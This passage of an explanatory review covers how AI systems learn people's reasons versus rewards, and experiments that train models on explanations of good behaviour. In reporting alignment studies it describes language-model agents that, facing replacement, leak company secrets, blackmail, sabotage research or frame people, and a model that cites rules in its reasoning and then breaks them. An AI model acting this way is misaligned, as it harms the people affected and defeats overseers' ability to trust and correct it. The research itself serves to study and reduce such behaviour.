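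GPT-4o judged these contests, and a small language model with no information about the annotators' motives wrote the explanations. The explanations may help because they point to features that good replies share, such as clarity and brevity. On that dataset, the chatbot trained with explanations wrote replies less than a fifth as long as the other chatbot's. *RationalRewards* (2026) does something similar for generated images, and gives the human verdict as a hint to the model that writes the explanation. Like reasons that developers write to train models, such explanations are written as justifications, and better performance with them isn't evidence that they match anyone's real reasons.

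*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses people's reasons, as well as their choices, to train a robot. Annotators made 350 comparisons between two paths across rough ground and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A neural network learned to predict both the choices and the ticked reasons. The robot then trained on a reward for reaching its goal plus the network's estimate of what people like, multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2.

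The researchers also tried a purely technical aid that penalises a reward function for large values and for abrupt changes between steps. The table shows how often three annotators preferred the resulting paths in blind comparisons, and how often the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| What the network trained on | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Reached goal, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 | Reached goal, weight 0.2 |
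|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33% | 67% | 23% | 65% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 73% | 67% | 68% |
| Choices and the penalty | 68% | 75% | 82% | 82% |
| All three | 67% | 78% | 80% | 73% |

Reasons clearly worked better than comparisons alone. But the penalty worked at least as well and didn't require asking people anything, and adding reasons to it made no consistent difference. Much of the benefit of reasons may therefore have come from stabilizing a network that had little training data. Comparing reasons with bare choices can easily mislead when the baseline is this weak.

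### Questions about features

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to learn more from a stated reason. In the main task, a person compares two mushrooms that differ in colour, shape, smell, texture, height and weight. The person says which mushroom is better, which has the better colour, shape and so on, and which features mattered to the decision.

The program treats any feature the person leaves out as irrelevant to that decision. If she chose the green mushroom over the red one and mentioned only colour, the program assumes she would make the same choice if the two mushrooms swapped weights, or swapped both weights and smells. It adds these imaginary comparisons to its data. If the two options differ in five unmentioned features, one answer adds 31 comparisons. This works like the test with the coloured cups, except that the learner trusts the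 person's word instead of swapping the cups.

The method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, especially when only one feature mattered. It also outperformed plain comparisons in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 turned people's loosely worded descriptions into a list of relevant features. In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, it again did better than plain comparisons, and participants didn't find it significantly more frustrating.

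However, Peng and colleagues gave the participants a reward function, trained them to use it, and asked them to answer according to it rather than their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can pass on reasons they have just been given, which is easier than knowing why they like something. The method also assumes that a mushroom's value is the sum of its features' values, and that people don't care about features they don't mention. But Miriam might not mention her employer's rule because she takes it for granted.

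More recent methods use more carefully chosen questions. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) shows a person two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature, or whether both respect it equally. For example, how far a robot should stay from a stove may depend on whether the stove is on. The learner uses the answers to work out how a feature's meaning changes with context before asking how much the feature matters.

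*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests, in a user study, whether people teach a robot better when an explanation first names the feature that the robot's reward function leaves unclear. People then know what their answer is for, but naming the feature might also make them give it more weight than they normally would.

### When a stated reason adds most

A stated reason is most useful when no past choice could have given the same information. For example, Miriam's past choices can't show whether she dislikes flu mainly because of the fever or, like her sister, because of the missed work. Suppose an observer starts by giving each reason a 50% probability. If Miriam says "it's the fever", and people in her position are right about this 70% of the time, the observer should raise the probability that fever is her main reason to 70%.

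The observer can learn more by checking her stated reason against what she does. Suppose her employer introduces sick pay, so missing work no longer matters to her. Catching flu would now lose her 70 points if she minds the fever most and 30 if she minded the missed work most. She would go to the clinic 86% of the time in the first case and 41% in the second, if the trip, the discount and the risks are the same as in the original example. If she goes, the probability that she told the truth about the fever rises from 70% to 83%. If she stays at home, it falls to 36%.

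A check like this also helps an assistant judge how far to trust Miriam's later explanations. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, people's accuracy about their own reasons ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits measured reliably predicted it. People who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others, so an assistant can't find out whether Miriam knows her own reasons just by asking her. But it can ask about several choices she is about to make, see how often her explanations predict them, and weigh her other explanations accordingly.

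## Do learned reasons carry over to new situations better than learned rewards?

Knowing Miriam's reasons helps an assistant most when she faces a new kind of situation. The assistant has no record of her choices there, so it has to infer what she would want from what it already knows. There are good arguments that learned reasons are a better basis for this than learned rewards, but the evidence is weaker, and much of it comes from training AI systems rather than from learning about people.

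### A scorpion in the bedroom

People have attitudes to far more outcomes than they can act on, so a system that learns from behaviour has to predict the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to run away from one, so nobody could learn this by watching him. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger to him, feels the same way. The problem gets worse as AI systems become more capable, because they can affect more outcomes.

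He argues that people solve the problem by inferring values from other values. The cousin presumably cares about staying healthy and knows that scorpions sting. Similarly, people can infer from Miriam's fear of flu that she wants a vaccine, or infer the fear from her wish for the vaccine.

The main alternative to inferring people's reasons is to predict their preferences statistically. Spotify, for example, can use the tastes of similar listeners to predict whether you will like a band you have never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works for decisions that depend heavily on someone's personal circumstances, or for events without precedent, such as a new kind of catastrophe. He thinks a system that reasons from values would correctly predict that people would want to avoid such a catastrophe, because it would damage so much that they care about.

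But scorpions and catastrophes are easy cases. Pain, fear and disgust all count against the scorpion, so an observer could be wrong about most of the cousin's values and still get the answer right. A language model could get it right without reasoning about the cousin's values, because people have written about finding scorpions indoors. It would be harder to predict whether the cousin would accept an occasional scorpion in return for a beautiful house in the desert, because the observer would need to know how strong each value is and how likely the cousin thinks a sting would be.

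### Predicting choices in new contexts

Dietrich and List work out more exactly when reasons allow a prediction. A ranking of options can predict choices from a new menu only if it already includes every option on the menu. A reasons structure, which ranks bundles of the properties a person cares about, can also predict choices involving new options that combine familiar properties.

Suppose an observer has seen two choices by weak-willed William, the dinner guest who forgets his manners when he smells chocolate. From two small apples and a big banana, he politely took an apple. When the host added a small chocolate-covered pear, he took the banana. No music was playing either time. Dietrich and List describe three ways to predict what he will do next:

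- The cautious predictor makes a prediction only if the new basket offers the same bundles of properties as an old one, including properties that William doesn't care about.
- The semi-courageous predictor ignores those properties. The options as William sees them must match a set he has faced before, and the new context must have the same features as an old one.
- The courageous predictor also ignores any feature of the context that has not been seen to change what he cares about.

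| New basket | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small apples and a big banana | An apple | An apple | An apple |
| Two small oranges and a big mango | No prediction | An orange | An orange |
| Two small oranges and a big mango, with music playing | No prediction | No prediction | An orange |

Dietrich and List prove a theorem that gives a condition under which each predictor is always right. The cautious predictor is always right if some reasons structure explains all of William's choices, including those the observer hasn't seen. For the semi-courageous predictor, the particular reasons structure that the observer fitted to the old choices must extend to the new ones. For the courageous predictor, it must do so without any new feature of the context affecting what William cares about. If music also makes him forget his manners, the courageous predictor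 will be wrong about the orange.

The theorem shows what would have to stay the same for the predictions to be right, but it doesn't show that people's reasons do carry over. Dietrich and List think these conditions are more plausible when the observer has seen a large and representative range of contexts. For example, an observer who has only seen someone shop where there are no luxury goods can't tell whether luxury goods would change what the shopper cares about.

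They also argue that we should look for a person's real reasons. Two reasons structures may fit all her past choices equally well but predict different future choices. If one of them fits only by coincidence, nothing in particular would make it keep fitting.

### What a reward function can do as well

A reward function can also recombine properties if it scores them separately. Suppose it gives William 5 points for being polite, 3 for a big fruit and 1 for a small one, but none for politeness when he can smell chocolate. It then predicts, as his reasons structure does, that he will take an orange rather than the mango. Since choices can't reveal a person's reasons more precisely than they reveal that person's rewards, a learner with the right features and beliefs loses nothing by storing only the rewards.

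Many reward learners don't have the right features. Tan and colleagues point out that the reward models used to train chatbots usually represent a particular kind of judgement, such as how well a reply follows instructions. They expect these models to work reasonably well in that context but probably not outside it. Reasons therefore have a clear advantage over a reward attached to "vaccinated", but not necessarily over a reward attached to flu.

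Reasoning from inferred values can also go wrong, because every step has to be right. Suppose a new pill protects against flu. To predict that Miriam will want it, an assistant has to be right that she gets the flu shot because she fears flu, that she will believe the pill works, and that she doesn't mind taking pills. If each of these assumptions is 90% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 73%. With five such assumptions, it is 59%.

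Whether that is good enough depends on the alternatives. Suppose Miriam gains 3.4 points if the assistant orders the pill and she wants it, and loses 2 if it orders the pill and she doesn't. The assistant could also ask her first, which takes half a point's worth of her time.

| What the assistant does | If she wants the pill | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Orders it | 3.4 | −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
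| Asks, then does what she says | 2.9 | −0.5 |

If *p* is the probability that she wants the pill, ordering it is better than doing nothing when:

$$3.4p-2(1-p)>0$$

This is true when *p* is above 37%. Ordering is better than asking only when the expected loss from a mistake, 2(1 − *p*), is less than half a point, so *p* has to be above 75%. With links that are each 90% reliable, the assistant should act on a chain of two (81%) but ask about a chain of three. It could act on a chain of three if each link were about 91% reliable. If a mistake would lose Miriam 20 points instead of 2, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure.

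A wrong reason can also cause harm in many situations at once. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that Miriam fears flu, and acts on this in ten new situations with the same stakes as the pill. The expected gain is 23.2 points, the same as from ten independent guesses that are each 80% likely to be right. But there is a 20% chance that the shared reason is wrong and she loses 20 points, whereas ten independent guesses would almost never all be wrong.

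But if Miriam complains about the first mistake, the assistant can correct the other nine too. Relying on a shared reason is therefore most dangerous when mistakes are hard to notice or reverse.

### When a learner picks the wrong feature

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanied the one that mattered in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens while a system is learning a reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level made a similar mistake about its goal.

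In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in systems that learn from comparisons. Irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and an incomplete view of the situation could each make the learned reward worse. When a program optimised the wrong reward, it moved into situations unlike the training data, where it scored highly on the learned reward and badly on the true one. A learned reward that works in familiar situations may therefore fail once a system starts acting on it.

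Language models can make a similar mistake about why someone made a choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that learned only the preference for family medicine might steer the patient away from doctors in other specialties who explain things well.

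To test for this, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed language models 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. In each set, a moral value always came with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI system that avoided harm and spoke formally to one that promoted justice and spoke informally. The model then had to predict which system the user would choose when the features were swapped, so that the one that avoided harm spoke informally and the one that promoted justice spoke formally.

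On average, nine models followed the deeper value only 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every model was below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value helped a little, but not enough to reach 50%.

However, the value and the style explain the user's choices equally well, so the examples don't show which answer is right. The 30% measures what the models assume when the evidence is ambiguous. Most people would probably assume that avoiding harm matters more to someone than a formal tone, but for a user who did choose by tone, the models would usually have been right. A system that infers reasons from ambiguous choices needs sensible priors, and these models' priors seem to have favoured superficial features.

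### Adding a reason to each comparison

If someone's choices are ambiguous, a stated reason may help the learner choose the right feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of this in reward learning. In its example, someone training a robot arm always prefers it to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. A learner could conclude that the person likes large boxes or red ones. If it gives one point for being large and one for being red, it will score a large blue box and a small red one equally.

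In Hwang and colleagues' method, the person adds a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns this sentence into a vector ψ, and turns the description of the task into another vector, θ. A neural network represents what the robot did, τ, as a third vector, φ(τ). The reward is the product φ(τ)·θ, which the method splits into two parts:

$$r(\tau)=\frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,(\psi\cdot\theta)+\phi_\perp(\tau)\cdot\theta$$

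The first term is the part of the reward that lies in the direction of the stated reason. In the second, φ⊥(τ) is what remains of φ(τ) after removing that direction. Training pushes the first term to explain the person's preference by itself. In the strict version, it also pushes the second term to be equal for the two options, so colour should stop affecting the reward. A more lenient version only requires the second term to differ less between the options than the first does, which suits choices that people make for many reasons.

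In situations unlike the training data, the rewards learned with reasons identified the preferred option up to 1.5 times as accurately as two baselines did. One baseline learned from the same comparisons without reasons, and the other adapted Peng and colleagues' method of asking which features matter. On new tasks, robots trained with the rewards learned with reasons performed up to twice as well as those trained with the baselines.

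Giving a learner a reason in words doesn't guarantee that it will learn what the words mean. Suppose that in every comparison the large box is red and the person gives the same reason. A network that mapped "large" to colour would then fit the data as well as one that mapped it to size. The learner also needs comparisons with other reasons, or other tasks that use the same words, to learn what "large" refers to.

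The result is good evidence that stated reasons can help a learner generalise. But a person supplied the reasons, so it doesn't show that inferring them from behaviour would help. The learner also still outputs a reward function, which suggests that reasons can help it find the right features even if it doesn't store the reasons separately.

### Training AI systems on reasons

Other evidence comes from experiments in which developers explain to an AI system why it should behave in a certain way. These experiments test whether training that includes reasons carries over to new situations better than training on the behaviour alone. They don't test value learning directly, because the developers supply the reasons rather than the system inferring them from anybody's behaviour.

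*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between a language model's general training on text and its fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents about its spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave and why.

In a simple demonstration, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

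Li and colleagues then tested larger models as email agents at a company. Each agent discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples of good behaviour, with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
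| Documents about the spec, then the same kind of examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference, even though the examples were simple conversations unlike the test. But the spec discussed self-preservation and how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, so the subject of the test was not new to the models. The gap also narrowed with more fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, and at the high end, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents. Only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped at that point.

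They also compared explanations with more detailed rules. One spec stated five rules, another added the values behind them, and a third instead added subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining the rules therefore had some advantage, but much of the benefit may come from saying more about what the developer wants.

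### Does the reason explain the improvement?

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could with six language models. If a model learns to see a value as the reason for its cheese preferences, the documents and the cheese conversations should have a bigger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. For a trait *T*, such as favouring affordable things, this means:

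$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{cheese only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}>0$$

Six of the twelve tests showed a clear positive effect, one was borderline and five showed no clear effect. In three of the six models, the pro-American documents had more influence without the cheese conversations than with them. Those models seem to have absorbed the values in the documents without connecting them to cheese.

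The email-agent result held up much better. When Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released, they measured rates of harmful behaviour of 3% and 11%, close to the reported 5% and 7%. But the effect weakened when some examples contradicted the spec. They trained a new version of Qwen2.5, which behaved harmfully 6% of the time. When 2% of the examples were contradictory, this rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that hadn't read the documents. At 20%, it reached 67%, about the same as before any alignment training.

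Baines and colleagues also built a test in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work out fairly, and others read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the models followed the motive from their documents 90% of the time for the charter and 92% for cost.

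Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced these figures to 13% and 46%. Baines and colleagues see this sensitivity to a few examples as a serious weakness. It is one for a developer whose data contains mistakes, but it is less clearly a fault in a system that is trying to learn someone's motives, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives and only the 164 distinguish them. Similarly, an observer should learn more about Miriam from the one autumn when her employer drops its rule than from all the years before.

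Describing a rule was also much less effective than demonstrating it. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the largest model followed the charter 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it hadn't. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents.

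A model can also cite a reason without acting on it. When Baines and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning instead of examples, one model often discussed the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

### Explaining good behaviour to Claude

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe similar experiments at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Their tests gave an AI agent the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something harmful in 22% of cases.

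The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted. This reduced how often the model gave in, but only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3%.

They got even better results from a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. With 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice, the rate fell to about 1%. Reaching the same level with transcripts that resembled the test took about 85 million tokens. The advice also improved results on a broader test of misbehaviour, so its effect wasn't limited to blackmail and similar temptations.

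This is strong evidence that the content of the training examples matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The researchers produced the better transcripts by giving the assistant instructions that also told it to be open and follow established rules. The advice had a further advantage because Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the explanations, the advice itself or both. A clearer test would keep the advice fixed and vary only the reasons given for it.

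Training on text about good behaviour doesn't always have a lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares a model trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well with one trained on documents about systems that behaved badly. After further training in reasoning, the two models differed little on realistic tests. The documents told stories instead of explaining a developer's rules, and the researchers deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow. The result is evidence against relying on such documents alone, but not against combining explanations with examples.

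Behaviour learned from rewards can also carry over to new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour also improved in areas outside the training, and the improvements persisted when people pressured it to behave badly. Rewarding a model across varied situations may therefore provide some of the benefit that others have attributed to reasons.

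### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares a system that infers people's reasons from their behaviour with an equally capable system that infers only their rewards. A fair comparison could work as follows:

1. Real people make a series of everyday choices that several motives could explain, such as whether to get a flu shot that their employer requires.
2. One learner infers a reward for each option. Another infers rewards for the options' properties and has a model of what people believe. A third also infers which ends and properties explain each preference. All three use the same choices, language model and background knowledge.
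3. The researchers change the circumstances so that the motives lead to different choices, for example by ending the employer's rule. They record each learner's predictions before the participants choose again.
4. They measure how many choices each learner predicts correctly, and how much worse off people would be if an assistant acted on the mistakes.

The learner that scores properties is important because a learner that scores only whole options would be too easy to beat. If the third learner did better than the first but no better than the second, the benefit would come from having the right features and beliefs. If it did better than both, representing reasons explicitly would also have helped.

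The researchers could also give another learner the participants' own explanations, and give a comparison learner explanations from other people. Comparing the two would show whether the content of the explanations mattered. Some of the changes in step 3 should also be irrelevant to every likely motive, because otherwise a learner could do well just by expecting people to change their minds.

The test would have to be fairly large. If one learner were right 70% of the time and another 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 independent predictions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated choices by the same person aren't independent, so researchers might need several hundred participants.

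### When a reason rests on a mistake

Even a system that inferred someone's reasons perfectly would have to decide what to do about a bad one. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a man smokes only because he wrongly thinks it barely harms his health. Suppose he asks his assistant to order cigarettes, and smoking gives him pleasure worth 10 points. He thinks the harm to his health amounts to 2 points, but he would put it at 40 if he knew the facts. Smoking therefore seems to be worth 8 points to him, when by his own standards it leaves him 30 points worse off.

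The assistant could order the cigarettes. This respects the smoker's right to run his own life and doesn't require the assistant to be right about what he believes. He may know the risks and enjoy smoking enough to accept them, in which case his purchases would look the same. An assistant that overruled people whenever it inferred a mistake would sometimes overrule people who weren't mistaken. But if he is mistaken, ordering the cigarettes helps him damage something he cares about much more than smoking.

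Alternatively, the assistant could serve the smoker's underlying goal, his health. Tan and colleagues discuss a version of this idea, in which AI systems aim to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. In simple cases, a helpful person would do the same. If Ben picks up anchovies because he misread the can, nobody would object to an assistant that handed him the tuna. But an assistant that didn't order the smoker's cigarettes, and didn't tell him, would be managing his life without his agreement, even if he would later be glad of it.

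Tan and colleagues prefer to ask what a good assistant would do. In their view, a good assistant isn't overconfident about what people want, understands that their preferences come from deeper values, and helps them make informed choices without taking over. Such an assistant would presumably tell the smoker about the risk, offer to help him stop, and respect his decision.

Suppose hearing about the risk takes up half a point's worth of the smoker's time, and he believes what he hears. If he is mistaken about the risk, telling him leaves him 30 points better off, before counting that time, than ordering the cigarettes without comment. If he already knows the risk, telling him avoids the 8-point loss he would suffer if the assistant withheld them. Telling him is the best of the three options whenever the probability that he is mistaken is between about 2% and 94%. Above 94%, withholding the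 cigarettes scores higher, but the calculation leaves out his right to decide. Many people would think he should hear the facts and choose for himself even then.

The standard of a good assistant is less definite than a preference or an end. Tan and colleagues accept that society would have to decide together what that standard requires. People will disagree, for example, about how often an assistant should mention the risk, or whether it should mention the risk at all to someone who has asked it not to.

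The smoker may also believe the figures and still ask for cigarettes, either because he has decided that the pleasure is worth the risk or because he is addicted and wishes he could stop. Tan and colleagues note that a preference produced by an addictive environment is no better informed than the one it replaced, so his informed preference may not be a good guide here. The assistant could ask whether he would like help to quit and, if he says yes, agree with him on what to do the next time he asks for a packet.
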